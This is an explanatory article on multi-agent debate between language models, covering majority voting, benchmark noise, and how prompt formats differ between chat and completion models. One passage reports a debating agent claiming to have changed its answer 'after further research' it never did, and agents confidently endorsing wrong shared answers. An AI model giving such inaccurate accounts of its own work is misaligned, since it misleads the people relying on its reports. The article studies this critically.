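# Multi-agent debate between language models, and how to compare chat and completion models fairly

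## What debate between models is meant to do, and what a fair test needs

Multi-agent debate is a method for improving the answers of large language models. Several instances of a model, called agents, answer the same question separately, then receive one another's answers and revise their own. After one or more such exchanges, the group settles on one answer. A round is one pass in which every agent answers. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) had three agents, all running on the model behind ChatGPT, debate school arithmetic problems for two rounds. The group's answer was right 85% of the time, compared with 77% for a single agent.

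Debate is appealing largely because it needs no training and no access to a model's internals. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 141 studies and found no agreed definition of debate. Its own definition requires two or more AI agents discussing the same task, with room for opposing arguments over multiple rounds. This excludes a single model criticising its own draft and a chain of agents that only pass work along. Designs that meet the definition still differ on whether the agents must reach consensus and whether a separate judge decides the outcome.

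An older proposal, also called debate, has a different purpose. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, wanted a way for people to supervise AI systems whose work they cannot check directly. Two agents answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so each agent gains by exposing the other's errors. The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical question. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) later tested the idea with judges who had limited access to the text under discussion. This kind of debate succeeds if a weaker judge reaches the truth. The debates of Du and colleagues have no judge, and they succeed if the group is right more often than some simpler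 method would be.

### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model works one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A sampling program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

The temperature, T, controls how random the choice of token is. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one. If three candidate tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, T = 1 leaves them unchanged, while T = 0.5 changes them to about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. By convention, T = 0 means always taking the most probable token, which is known as greedy decoding. The best setting depends on how many tries the model gets. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, got their best results at T = 0 with one guess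 per problem and at T = 0.7 with a hundred. This makes sense because greedy decoding would produce nearly the same guess every time.

At any temperature above zero, sampling a different token early in a solution can change the rest, because every later token depends on the earlier ones. In an example from Du and colleagues, a chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent worked out 140 rubies and 280 emeralds and gave the correct total, 595. Another copy of the same model, with the same prompt, set up the algebra wrongly and arrived at 225 by trial and error. Debate between copies of one model depends on this variation, because there would be nothing to discuss if every copy began with the same answer.

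### Models that continue text and models that reply

A completion model, also called a base model, has learned only to continue text. Given the bare question "What is the capital of France?", it may answer, but it may just as well continue with "What is the capital of Spain?", because such questions often appear in lists. A chat-tuned model has been trained further to answer messages in a conversation, so it replies that the capital is Paris.

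Lambert, in *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, says that base models can't take a bare question, so test prompts for them included solved examples whose pattern the model could continue. A prompt with such examples is few-shot, and one without them is zero-shot. Lambert's claim is a little too strong, because GPT-3, a completion model, did better than chance without examples when Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) tested it on four-option exam questions in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*. With only a heading and the word "Answer:" at the end, the largest version scored about 38%, compared with 44% with up to five examples and 25% for guessing. But they took its choice from the probabilities of the letters A to D, so it couldn't start writing another question instead of answering. A completion model that has to write out its answer doesn't have that restriction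 to help it. A chat-tuned model mainly needs the speaker labels that surrounded each message in its training.

Both kinds of model do better on many problems if they first write out their reasoning, which is called a chain of thought. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) added worked steps to the solved examples in a few-shot prompt. One test question was about a cafeteria that had 23 apples, used 20 and bought 6 more. Without worked steps in the prompt, the model answered 27. With them, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), this method raised accuracy from 16% to 47% on one set of school word problems and has been a standard way of prompting ever since.

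Wei and colleagues also had models print a row of dots in place of the reasoning, and accuracy was about the same as with no reasoning, so extra length alone did not produce the gain. If the debating agents reasoned in writing and the single agent didn't, the comparison would mostly measure the effect of chain of thought.

### What a group gains without talking

A much simpler way to use several answers is to take the most frequent one. This is called a majority vote, even when the winner has less than half the votes. When the answers are independent chains of thought from one model, the method is called self-consistency. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They drew 40 solutions per problem from PaLM-540B, a large Google completion model, with no solution influencing another. On the same kind of school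 word problems, accuracy rose from 56.5% with one greedy solution to 74.4% with the vote.

A small calculation shows where such a gain comes from. Take a question with two options and five independent answers, each right with probability 0.6. The majority is right if three, four or all five answers are right:

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 ≈ 0.68

A group of five is right 68% of the time, although each member is right only 60% of the time. With 25 answers, the figure is about 85%. No member has persuaded another, yet the gain from five answers is as large as the eight-point lead that Du and colleagues' agents had over a single agent.

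With more than two options, a vote can succeed even when most individual answers are wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a model that is right with probability 0.3. If its wrong answers are spread over many values, the right one still gets the most votes. Wang and colleagues had this in mind when they proposed that correct lines of reasoning agree on a final answer more often than incorrect ones do.

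Majority voting lowers accuracy when the model leans towards a wrong answer. With two options and a 0.4 probability of answering correctly, the majority of five answers is right only 32% of the time. The 0.6 in the earlier example is the probability of a correct answer on each question, not an average over a test. A model that always gets six questions in ten right and always gets the other four wrong also scores 60%, but voting among its answers doesn't raise that score.

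Real models lie between these cases. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 answers from each of two small chat-tuned models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Voting made a correct answer less likely on 56.6% of the questions for one model and 65.7% for the other. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% and from 27.3% to 31.3%, because accuracy improved a lot on a minority of questions.

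A model's wrong answers also often match each other. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared Qwen3 models with their long-reasoning mode on and off, changing nothing else. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. In one, on competition mathematics, the chance rose from 38% to 51%. Separate answers from one model don't affect each other, but they share the model's misconceptions, which limits how much voting can help. This is also the strongest reason to hope that discussion might do more, if an agent with the right argument can persuade a wrong majority.

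### The tests that recur

Four sets of questions recur in this work. Cobbe and colleagues' GSM8K has 8,500 school word problems, about 1,000 of them for testing. Each problem takes two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic, and the answer is a number. The debate and self-consistency scores above come from this set.

MMLU, from Hendrycks and colleagues, has 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. It tests knowledge at least as much as reasoning.

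*CommonsenseQA* (Talmor, Herzig and colleagues, 2018) contains 12,247 five-option questions about everyday life, such as where one would not want a fox (a hen house). Crowd workers wrote the questions around related concepts from a knowledge base so that the wrong options would be plausible. People scored 89% on it.

MATH-500 is a harder set of problems, taken from the MATH dataset. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021) introduced the full dataset, which has 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, with final answers that a program can check by exact match. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) used most of the test problems for training and held back the 500 that make up MATH-500, chosen at random.

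The form of the answer affects how much a vote can help. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, PaLM-540B gained 17.9 points on GSM8K but only 1.7 on CommonsenseQA. It had less room to improve on CommonsenseQA, where it started at 79%, but it could still have gained up to 21 points. A likelier explanation for the smaller gain is that wrong answers can be spread over any number of values on GSM8K, but over only four options on CommonsenseQA.

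The strongest models now leave too little headroom on all four sets. Several score above 90% on MMLU, as *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes, and the reports on GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 give no score for MMLU or MATH-500. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) found that on recent models the gains from extra samples level off early and sometimes reverse. Some of the remaining errors also come from the test sets themselves. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) found label errors throughout popular test sets, though leading models still failed some simple word problems after they cleaned up questions from fifteen of the sets. For a model that scores 97%, two faulty questions in every hundred would account for most of the apparent headroom.

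### Every gain is a difference between two scores

In the GSM8K experiment of Du and colleagues, debate scored eight points higher than a single agent. A majority vote among agents that never saw each other's work achieved half of that gain, scoring 81%. The other four points are about the size of the margin of error on each score (3.9 for the vote, 3.5 for the debate), and the debating agents each answered twice. A fair comparison would give both methods the same amount of computation, known as a matched budget.

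Three things can change a score while the model stays the same: the amount of computation, the format of the prompt, and answer extraction. Lambert cites a case in which a formatting mismatch took a model from 60% to nearly zero. Answer extraction is the step in which a program finds the final answer in the model's output. If the program searches for the words "The answer is" and the model ends on a bare number, a correct solution is marked wrong. Scores also vary between repeat runs because of sampling noise. Lambert puts the standard deviation at about 0.2 points on MMLU and 1.5 on GPQA.

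These problems affect debate experiments for the same reason they affect comparisons between chat-tuned and completion models. Both measure the difference between two scores, so anything that shifts only one score can be mistaken for a real effect. Suppose a completion model solves problems correctly but keeps writing after it gives the answer, so that the extraction program misses one answer in ten. If the debate prompt reminds the agents to state their final answer clearly, debate will appear to gain up to ten points without improving any reasoning.

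Testing whether debate helps one kind of model more than the other requires four scores, one with debate and one without for each kind. The comparison also has to account for how much room each kind has to improve, as Althoubi's voting results on MATH-500 show. Going from one answer to eight added 3.5 points for models without long reasoning and 1.1 points for models with it. The first gain is about three times as large, but the reasoning models already scored around 95% and had fewer errors left to fix. As a share of the questions each group still got wrong, the gain was a quarter for both.

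## Running the basic debate procedure

A basic debate needs a model, two prompts and a way to count votes. With n agents and r rounds, the procedure of Du and colleagues has five steps:

1. Put the question to each agent in a separate conversation, and collect an answer with its reasoning.
2. Copy the other agents' full replies into each agent's conversation and ask for an updated answer.
3. Collect the revised answers.
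4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every agent has answered r times.
5. Read the final answer out of each agent's last reply and take the most frequent one.

In pseudocode:

```
for each agent i:
    history[i] = [starting prompt with the question]
    reply[i] = model(history[i])
    add reply[i] to history[i]

repeat r - 1 times:
    previous = copy of reply
    for each agent i:
        add to history[i]: previous[j] for every j other than i,
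                           then the revision request
        reply[i] = model(history[i])
        add reply[i] to history[i]

return the most frequent final answer in reply
```

In the code that Du and colleagues released, each agent reads the other agents' answers from the previous round, so the order in which the program calls the agents doesn't matter. Each agent also keeps its whole history, in which its own earlier answers appear as its replies and the other agents' answers appear in user messages. If the vote ties, the program picks whichever tied answer comes first in the list. With three agents, a tie means three different answers, so the first agent's answer wins.

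The number of rounds includes the first answers, so in a two-round debate each agent answers once independently and then revises once. Other papers count rounds differently, and some use more than one count. *Let Models Speak Ciphers* (Pham, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives pseudocode for two kinds of debate, and three rounds mean three answers per agent in one but four in the other. Its experiments used the first count, with two agents giving five replies in three rounds because only one had to answer in the last round. Anyone comparing two debate results should therefore check how many times each agent answered.

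### What the prompts ask for

In their starting prompt for GSM8K, Du and colleagues ask the model to solve the problem, explain its reasoning and end with a single number in a box. In the revision prompt, they present the other agents' solutions, ask the model to use them as additional information, and repeat the problem and the formatting request. For MMLU, they also tell the agent to examine its own solution alongside the others. They don't ask agents in any of these prompts to attack another's answer or defend their own, so the procedure is closer to revising an answer after seeing other solutions than to a debate in the ordinary sense.

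Small changes in a prompt's wording affect how readily agents adopt each other's answers. Du and colleagues compared a "short" and a "long" prompt, named for the length of debate they produce. The short prompt asks for an updated answer based on the other agents' opinions, while the long prompt asks the agent to treat those opinions as additional advice, which leaves more weight on its own answer. After three rounds on GSM8K, GPT-3.5 agents agreed 96.1% of the time with the short prompt and 92.3% with the long one, and GPT-4 agents agreed 99.7% and 97.0% of the time. Agents given the long prompt took more rounds to agree, but the group's final answer was right more often.

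Du and colleagues suspected that chat training makes agents agreeable, and compared a chat-tuned Llama model with one that lacked that training. After debate, the chat-tuned agents agreed 62.7% of the time on GSM8K and 100% on MMLU, while the other model's agents agreed 51.3% and 74.3%. Du and colleagues describe the chat-tuned model as Llama 2 and the other only as Llama 7B, so the two may differ in more than chat training. These agreement rates alone don't show which model gained more accuracy from debating.

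Rewording the prompts without changing their aim had little effect. When Du and colleagues had ChatGPT paraphrase them, the score went from 85.0% to 86.0% on GSM8K and from 81.8% to 84.0% on arithmetic. The content of the messages seems to matter more. When agents saw only each other's final answers, without the reasoning, accuracy fell from 85.0% to 81.6% on GSM8K and from 71.1% to 63.0% on MMLU, no better than a single agent's 63.9%. With 100 questions per test, neither drop is conclusive, but both fit the idea that agents use the arguments they read rather than just adopting the most common answer.

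### One question through the procedure

The treasure-chest problem is an example of revision. After the first round, agent 2 had the correct total of 595 gems and agent 1 had 225.

For the second round, the program pasted each agent's solution into the other's conversation. Agent 2 kept its answer. Agent 1 compared the two solutions and accepted that there were 175 − 35 = 140 rubies. But it held on to part of its old equation and took 35 away from the number of emeralds, which should have been 280:

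2 × 140 − 35 = 245 emeralds

175 + 140 + 245 = 560 gems

After two rounds, the number Du and colleagues used for most of their results, agent 1 answered 560 and the other agent answered 595. The tie rule in the released code would have selected agent 1's answer, which is wrong. Agent 1 did not switch to 595 until the third round.

Agent 1's last reply doesn't explain what was wrong with 560. It only states agreement with the other agent's figures, so the transcript doesn't show whether Agent 1 followed the argument or simply deferred.

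In another example from Du and colleagues, three agents evaluated 8 + 14 × 15 + 20 − 3 × 26. Their first answers were 236, −214 and 210, but after debating, all three gave the correct answer, 160. A vote on the first answers could not have produced 160 because no agent had proposed it. Still, the agents might have corrected their arithmetic on a second attempt without seeing each other's work.

### Counting the cost

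A debate with n agents and r rounds takes n × r calls to the model, so three agents and three rounds need nine. If every reply is 300 tokens long, the debate generates 2,700 tokens in total.

They read much more than that. In the first round an agent reads only the question. In the second, its conversation also contains its own first reply and one from each of the other two agents, which makes 900 tokens. In the third, three more replies bring this to 1,800. Over three agents, that is 3 × (900 + 1,800) = 8,100 tokens of replies, with the question and instructions on top. For replies of L tokens, the general formula is

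tokens of replies read = L × n² × r(r − 1) / 2

Doubling the number of agents quadruples the number of tokens they read, and going from three rounds to six multiplies it by five. Passing on only the latest round's replies would cut the total from 8,100 tokens to 5,400.

A majority vote among nine independent answers has the same budget as the debate if we count calls (nine) or tokens written (2,700). The budgets differ if we also count the tokens in replies that agents read. No agent in the vote reads another's reply, so its total stays at 2,700, while the debate's rises to 10,800, four times as many.

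Du and colleagues counted only generated tokens. On GSM8K, a single agent used about 112 tokens per question, a vote among six answers used 660, and a debate with three agents and two rounds used 524. The debate used fewer tokens than the vote because revisions are short. If each first answer took 112 tokens, each revision took about 63, roughly enough to agree and restate a calculation. On MMLU, the debate used more tokens than the vote, 528 compared with 422.

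### The original results

Du and colleagues ran nearly all their tests on gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, a 2023 version of the model behind ChatGPT. They mostly used three agents and two rounds, citing computing cost. They used 100 questions each for arithmetic, GSM8K and MMLU. Each arithmetic problem had the same form as the one above, with six random numbers.

| Method | Arithmetic | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
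| Single agent | 67.0% | 77.0% | 63.9% |
| Single agent, rechecking its answer once | 72.1% | 75.0% | 57.7% |
| Majority vote, 2023 preprint | 69.0% | 81.0% | none |
| Majority vote, 2024 publication | 75.0% | 81.0% | 67.0% |
| Debate | 81.8% | 85.0% | 71.1% |

The vote has two rows because its arithmetic score changed between the preprint and the published version of the paper by Du and colleagues. Debate beat the vote on arithmetic by 12.8 points in the preprint and by 6.8 in the published version. The debate score was the same in both, so the lead shrank by nearly half only because the vote's score rose.

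According to the published paper, the vote used six answers, to match three agents answering twice. The token counts are consistent with this, since 660 is about six times 112. Debate's advantage on GSM8K therefore did not come from making more calls, though its agents had more input text.

Debate also improved accuracy on two tasks outside the table. On naming a legal destination square for a chess piece, accuracy was 29.3% for a single agent, 36.0% for the vote and 45.2% for debate. On writing short biographies of computer scientists, which ChatGPT judged against a list of known facts, accuracy rose from 66.0% for a single agent to 73.8% with debate. The biography task had no vote for comparison, because a set of different biographies has no most frequent answer.

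A debating agent sees other agents' answers and also gets a second attempt, so comparing debate with a vote among first attempts doesn't show how much each contributes. To test the second attempt alone, Du and colleagues had several agents recheck their own work without seeing anyone else's, then vote. This scored 76.0% on arithmetic, 80.0% on GSM8K and 65.0% on MMLU, all close to the scores from the ordinary vote. The second attempt alone doesn't seem to account for debate's lead over the vote.

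### How much the four-point lead can bear

On GSM8K, debate beat the vote by 85% to 81%, a difference of four questions in a hundred. The standard error of a score measures how much it would typically vary if the test contained different questions of the same kind. For a score p on N questions marked right or wrong, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives it as √(p(1 − p)/N). If the two runs are treated as independent, the errors combine like this:

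vote: √(0.81 × 0.19 / 100) = 0.039

debate: √(0.85 × 0.15 / 100) = 0.036

difference: √(0.039² + 0.036²) = 0.053

The lead is 4 points with a standard error of 5.3. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from about −6 to +14 points, so this result alone can't rule out that debate was worse.

That calculation is too pessimistic, because Du and colleagues gave every method the same problems. A hard problem tends to be hard for both methods, and comparing them question by question cancels out this shared difficulty. Miller's paired method scores each question +1 if only debate got it right, −1 if only the vote did, and 0 otherwise, then takes the standard error of the average score.

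The answer depends on how many questions the methods disagreed on, which the published totals don't reveal. Suppose debate alone was right on ten questions and the vote alone on six. The lead is still four points, and its standard error is

√((0.16 − 0.04²) / 100) = 0.040

If debate instead fixed four of the vote's errors and introduced none, the accuracies would still be 85% and 81%, but the standard error would be 2.0 points, about half the lead.

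The first case is closer to what usually happens between models. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the paired standard error is usually about as large as the standard error of a single score. Here that would be about 4 points, which makes the lead about one standard error. The paired standard error could be lower here, because two methods that share a model may agree more often than two different models do.

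Repeating the runs would help too. Wang found that more of the noise in a paired comparison usually comes from randomness in the models' answers than from the choice of questions, and averaging over repeated runs reduces the noise from that randomness. On a coding test with 164 questions, pairing reduced the standard error of a difference from 6 points to 4, and averaging over runs as well reduced it to between 1 and 2.

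Du and colleagues repeated the GSM8K experiment on two further sets of problems. Debate scored 81% against 76% for the vote on one set, and 84% against 76% on the other. If the three sets don't overlap, debate's combined lead is 5.7 points over 300 questions, with an unpaired standard error of 3.2. This is much better evidence than the headline result, and a paired analysis might well show a lead of more than two standard errors, the usual threshold.

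Debate also beat the vote in every comparison that Du and colleagues reported, including tests with GPT-4 (56% to 45% on MATH), with a small chat-tuned Llama and with few-shot prompts. Some of these comparisons reuse the same questions, so they aren't all independent, but noise alone would be unlikely to favour debate every time. The size of the advantage is much less certain than its direction, and the advantage may not carry over to other models. Pham and colleagues compared the procedure with a vote among five answers on two Llama models, and the two methods scored within about a point of each other on GSM8K. Later tests with matched budgets have raised further doubts.

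The released code is worth checking before re-running the experiments. Its arithmetic script defaults to two agents and three rounds, while the main results use three agents and two rounds. Its GSM8K marking script also counts a group of agents as correct when the most common outcome is that the script finds no number in an agent's reply. This should almost never happen on word problems, but it would be easy to carry the mistake over to a test where it does happen.

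### More agents, more rounds and shorter messages

Du and colleagues found that accuracy on arithmetic kept rising as they added agents, with the number of rounds fixed at two. With three agents, accuracy rose with each round up to the fourth. In their preprint, they found that further rounds made little difference.

They also compared a two-round debate among ten agents with a vote among 50 answers. Debate scored higher on arithmetic (96% to 92%), GSM8K (89% to 85%) and MMLU (71% to 67%), and used 20 calls instead of 50. On MMLU, however, ten agents did no better than three, and 50 votes did no better than six. On GSM8K, the original three-agent debate matched the 50-answer vote's 85% with only six calls. These call counts leave out the ten replies that each of the ten agents had to read before revising.

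Having a model summarise the other agents' replies before passing them on shortens each agent's prompt. With three agents and two rounds, scores were higher with summaries, rising from 85.0% to 87.0% on GSM8K and from 71.1% to 73.0% on MMLU. Gains of about two points on 100 questions could easily be noise, but the summaries did no visible harm. This makes larger groups practical, although writing the summaries requires extra model calls.

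Du and colleagues tested one mixed team, ChatGPT and Google's Bard, on 20 GSM8K problems. Bard alone solved 11, ChatGPT alone solved 14, and the two debating solved 17. In one problem, Carla has to start a file download over after her computer restarts. Bard answered 100 minutes. ChatGPT answered 120 because it allowed only 60 minutes for the second download, which takes 100. After reading Bard's answer, ChatGPT counted the full 100 minutes and reached the correct total of 160.

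Twenty problems are too few to support a strong conclusion, since the standard error is about 10 points on ChatGPT's score and 8 on the joint score. The test also doesn't show that including Bard helped, because three copies of ChatGPT had already scored eight points higher than one copy on a larger set of problems. Later work on mixed teams tests this more carefully.

### Agreeing on the wrong answer

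Debates usually end in agreement, but the agreed answer can be wrong. One limitation Du and colleagues reported in their preprint is that agents would confidently affirm an incorrect answer and point out that it matched everyone else's.

In one of their transcripts, the agents abandon a correct answer. In the problem, Courtney reports an audience of 48 at a concert, which overstates the true number by 20%. Agent 1 solved 1.2x = 48 and got 40, which is right. Agent 2 took 20% off 48 and rounded the result to 38. In the second round agent 1 dropped its correct equation and switched to 38, and in the third both agents confirmed 38, whereas a vote between their first answers would have been a tie.

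In another transcript, two agents both answered 120 to a problem about socks and dishes whose answer is 180. Both had left out one person's socks, so each agent's reply confirmed the other's error. Du and colleagues noticed more generally that if all copies of a model gave the same answer at the start, it was very hard to persuade any of them to change it. This is useful when the shared answer is right, but it means that debate offers little protection against misconceptions the copies have in common.

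The published figures give a rough idea of how often groups agree on a wrong answer. On the chess task, Du and colleagues reported 96% agreement at the end of debate and 45.2% accuracy. If agreement means that all the agents gave the same answer, subtracting accuracy from agreement shows that at least half of the debates ended with every agent endorsing an illegal move. The same subtraction gives at least 18% of questions on MMLU and about 4% on GSM8K.

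The agents' statements of confidence also don't help to tell the cases apart. When Du and colleagues asked agents how sure they were, the agents reported high confidence in every answer, even where copies of the model contradicted each other. In a debate about where a computer scientist was born, one agent that had first said Spain changed its answer to Cuba "after further research". Cuba was correct, but the agent had done no research beyond reading the other agent's reply.

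## Putting the same question to a chat model and a completion model

Du and colleagues wrote their debate for a chat-tuned model, as a series of messages and replies. A completion model doesn't use messages and replies, so a tester has to write the debate out as ordinary text. That involves many small choices, several of which can change a score even when the question stays the same.

Chat and completion models differ less than this suggests. According to *Chat templates*, a guide to Hugging Face's model library, both kinds only continue a sequence of tokens. A chat template turns a list of messages into such a sequence by surrounding each message with a role name and special tokens. Each special token is a single entry in the model's vocabulary that marks structure instead of standing for a word.

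### What a chat template adds

The ChatML template, short for Chat Markup Language, comes from OpenAI, according to PyTorch's *ChatMLTemplate*. Alibaba's Qwen models use it too. In the layout given in Qwen's *Key Concepts*, the question "What is the capital of France?" becomes this sequence:

1. a special token that opens a turn
2. the word "user" and a line break
3. the question
4. a special token that ends the turn, and a line break
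5. the opening token again, the word "assistant" and a line break

The model continues from there, writing its reply and then the end-of-turn token, which tells the program to stop. The fifth item is the cue to reply, or generation prompt. Hugging Face warns that without it, a model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

The format in Meta's *Llama 3.1* has the same parts but builds them differently:

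| Part | ChatML in Qwen models | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the prompt | Nothing | One start-of-text token |
| Start of a message | Opening token, role name, line break | Role name between two header tokens, then a blank line |
| End of a message | End-of-turn token, line break | End-of-turn token |
| Cue to reply | Opening token, "assistant", line break | "assistant" between two header tokens, then a blank line |

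A completion version of Llama 3.1 needs only the start-of-text token before the text. Qwen's completion models don't need even that token. Qwen notes that these models haven't learned the chat template, so wrapping a question in ChatML gives them unfamiliar structure.

Even closely related models can use different templates. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B come from the same completion model, but Mistral's template marks the start and end of user messages, while Zephyr's marks who is speaking. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* shows that the header and end-of-turn tokens have new names in Llama 4. Hugging Face's *Welcome Llama 3* tells users to reproduce the chat format exactly, so it isn't safe to assume that an older model's template will work for a newer one.

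### One question in four forms

Take a multiple-choice question about photosynthesis. As bare text, it looks like this:

```
Question: Which gas do plants absorb for photosynthesis?
A. Oxygen
B. Nitrogen
C. Carbon dioxide
D. Helium
Answer:
```

The word "Answer:" invites a completion model to write an answer next, but nothing in the prompt settles whether that should be a letter, a phrase or a paragraph. A few-shot prompt settles it by example:

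```
Question: What is H2O?
A. Hydrogen
B. Water
C. Oxygen
D. Salt
Answer: B

Question: Which gas do plants absorb for photosynthesis?
A. Oxygen
B. Nitrogen
C. Carbon dioxide
D. Helium
Answer:
```

The simplest way to prompt a chat-tuned model is to put all of the bare text into a single templated user message and add the cue to reply. The user's message then ends with "Answer:", and several special tokens separate it from the model's answer.

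The last form presents the solved example as an earlier exchange in the conversation. The first user message contains the water question, the assistant's reply contains only the letter B, and a second user message contains the photosynthesis question. This shows a chat-tuned model very clearly what its replies should look like, because the model appears to have given one already. For the same reason, this form discourages written reasoning unless the example replies contain worked solutions.

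The evaluation harness from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, is a free program that runs standard tests on language models, and it can produce all four. It supplied the scores for Hugging Face's public leaderboard. According to EleutherAI's *Chat Templates*, the option `--apply_chat_template` turns on the model's template and automatically converts few-shot examples into turns. Adding `--fewshot_as_multiturn false` keeps the examples together in one message. EleutherAI's settings for the harness's main function list the template as off by default, so a tester who forgets the option gives a chat-tuned model raw text and gets no error.

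Some ready-made tests change two things at once. NVIDIA lists a chat variant of ARC, a set of school science questions, that applies a template and defaults to zero-shot, with no examples in the prompt. Comparing a chat-tuned model on that variant with a completion model on a few-shot version would mix the effect of the template with the effect of the examples.

### Small details that can move a score

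Some templates automatically add a system message, an opening instruction about how the model should behave. Hugging Face's *Chat Templates*, a page for its training library, reproduces the older Qwen2 template, which inserts "You are a helpful assistant." whenever the conversation lacks a system message. From Qwen3 onwards there is no default, so a tester who leaves the system message blank gives the two generations different prompts. Meta's example for Llama 3.1 also includes a knowledge cutoff and today's date, and if a program fills in the real date, the prompt changes every day. The harness option `--system_instruction` gives every model the same instruction, though a completion model receives it as the first lines of the text.

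The space before the answer matters because most tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens, attach a space to the word after it, so " C" and "C" are different tokens. The natural continuation is " C" after "Answer:" in plain text, but "C" at the start of a chat reply. The harness normally puts a space between prompt and answer, and EleutherAI removes it when the template is on. Anyone who builds templated prompts by hand has to do the same. Otherwise the test compares the probabilities of four tokens that the model would hardly ever write in that position, and their ranking may have little to do with the answer it would have given.

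A tester can also prefill the reply by writing its first words. The harness setting `gen_prefix` puts text such as "The answer is: " just after the cue to reply, or at the end of the prompt if there is no template. This is a convenient way to start both kinds of model at the same point. But with this prefix the model has to answer before it has written any reasoning, which would be a poor way to test arithmetic word problems. Prefilling can also happen by accident. If the last message in a conversation belongs to the assistant, Hugging Face's text-generation program treats it as unfinished and continues it. A debate script that left out the revision request would therefore get a longer version of the agent's old answer.

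Stop conditions differ more than anything else between the two kinds of model. A chat-tuned model ends its reply with an end-of-turn token. Llama 3.1 completion models end with a different token, which Meta says only completion models generate. After answering a few-shot question, a completion model may not stop at all and instead write another question, because the prompt's pattern suggests one comes next. The tester therefore supplies a stop string, such as "Question:", and the program cuts the output there. A line break is a riskier stop string because, although it works for one-letter answers, it cuts off a chain of thought after the first line and can leave an empty output if the reply begins with a line break.

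The limit on reply length can do similar damage. A code example in EleutherAI's *API Model Backend* for connecting a new service defaults to 256 tokens when the tester sets no limit. That is enough for a single-letter answer and usually for a school word problem, but Qwen gives 38,912 tokens as the maximum reply length for Qwen3 in thinking mode.

### Where the reasoning goes

Models such as Qwen3 start the reply with their reasoning, enclosed between two special tokens, and put the answer after it. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models use labelled channels, one for reasoning and another for the final answer. OpenAI warns that the models won't work correctly without this format.

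Most standard tests predate these conventions. Caillaut, Qader and colleagues (2025) complained about this in *The LLM Pro Finance Suite*, where they evaluated chat-tuned models for finance and used the harness for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. In the raw-text version of the test, the prompt has instructions to think step by step and finish with "the answer is (X)", and it ends with "Answer: Let's think step by step." They thought this suited completion models well.

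The chat version puts the same text inside the template. In the Qwen3 example that Caillaut and colleagues print, "Let's think step by step" comes at the end of the user's message, where no real user would write it. The assistant's reply then opens with an empty thinking section, and the reasoning follows in the part meant for the answer. Caillaut and colleagues called this format "at best, outdated" for modern chat models and rewrote every task they used. In their version, a system message gives the answer format, the user's message contains only the question and options, and the reasoning goes inside the thinking section.

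The thinking section is probably empty because of how the template fills in its parts. Hugging Face explains that text placed in the ordinary content of a reply closes the thinking section before the model starts writing, while text placed in a separate reasoning field leaves it open. A harness with only one field for a solution will put everything in the ordinary content.

The complaint is strongest for models with a thinking section. A chat-tuned model without one, such as Llama 3.1, loses much less when the request to think step by step comes in an odd place. The rewritten prompt also tells the model it is an expert in the subject and drops the request to think step by step, so it changes the instructions as well as their layout. Caillaut and colleagues found only small differences between formats on most tests, but Qwen3 32B's score on one coding test rose from 0.37 to 0.88.

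An empty thinking section isn't always a mistake, either. Liquid AI's template for LFM3-Omni-2B, a model that doesn't reason separately, puts one at the start of every reply. An empty section is a problem only if it doesn't match the format that model was trained on. The harness can also remove the thinking section before it marks an answer, but this doesn't fix a badly placed prompt. EleutherAI's *lm-eval 0.4.12* (2026) dates the setting for this to July 2025.

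### Completion endpoints and chat endpoints

Programs call a model through either a completion endpoint or a chat endpoint. A completion endpoint takes a single piece of text and returns a continuation. A chat endpoint takes a list of messages, each with a role and content, and the server uses a template to turn them into a single prompt. The chat endpoint is easier to use, but the tester can't see the final prompt.

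The choice also determines how a test can score answers. Log-likelihood scoring generates nothing. It adds each answer option to the prompt in turn and calculates how probable the model finds it:

log P(answer | prompt) = sum over the answer's tokens of log P(token | prompt and earlier answer tokens)

If the model gives "Carbon" a probability of 0.5 and then "dioxide" 0.8, the option "Carbon dioxide" has probability 0.4 and a score of log 0.4 ≈ −0.92. The program picks the option with the highest score.

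EleutherAI's evaluation harness scores some tasks, including the usual version of MMLU, by the probabilities a model assigns to answers that the harness supplies. It supports these tasks only on completion endpoints, because chat endpoints generally report probabilities only for tokens the model has just generated, if they report them at all.

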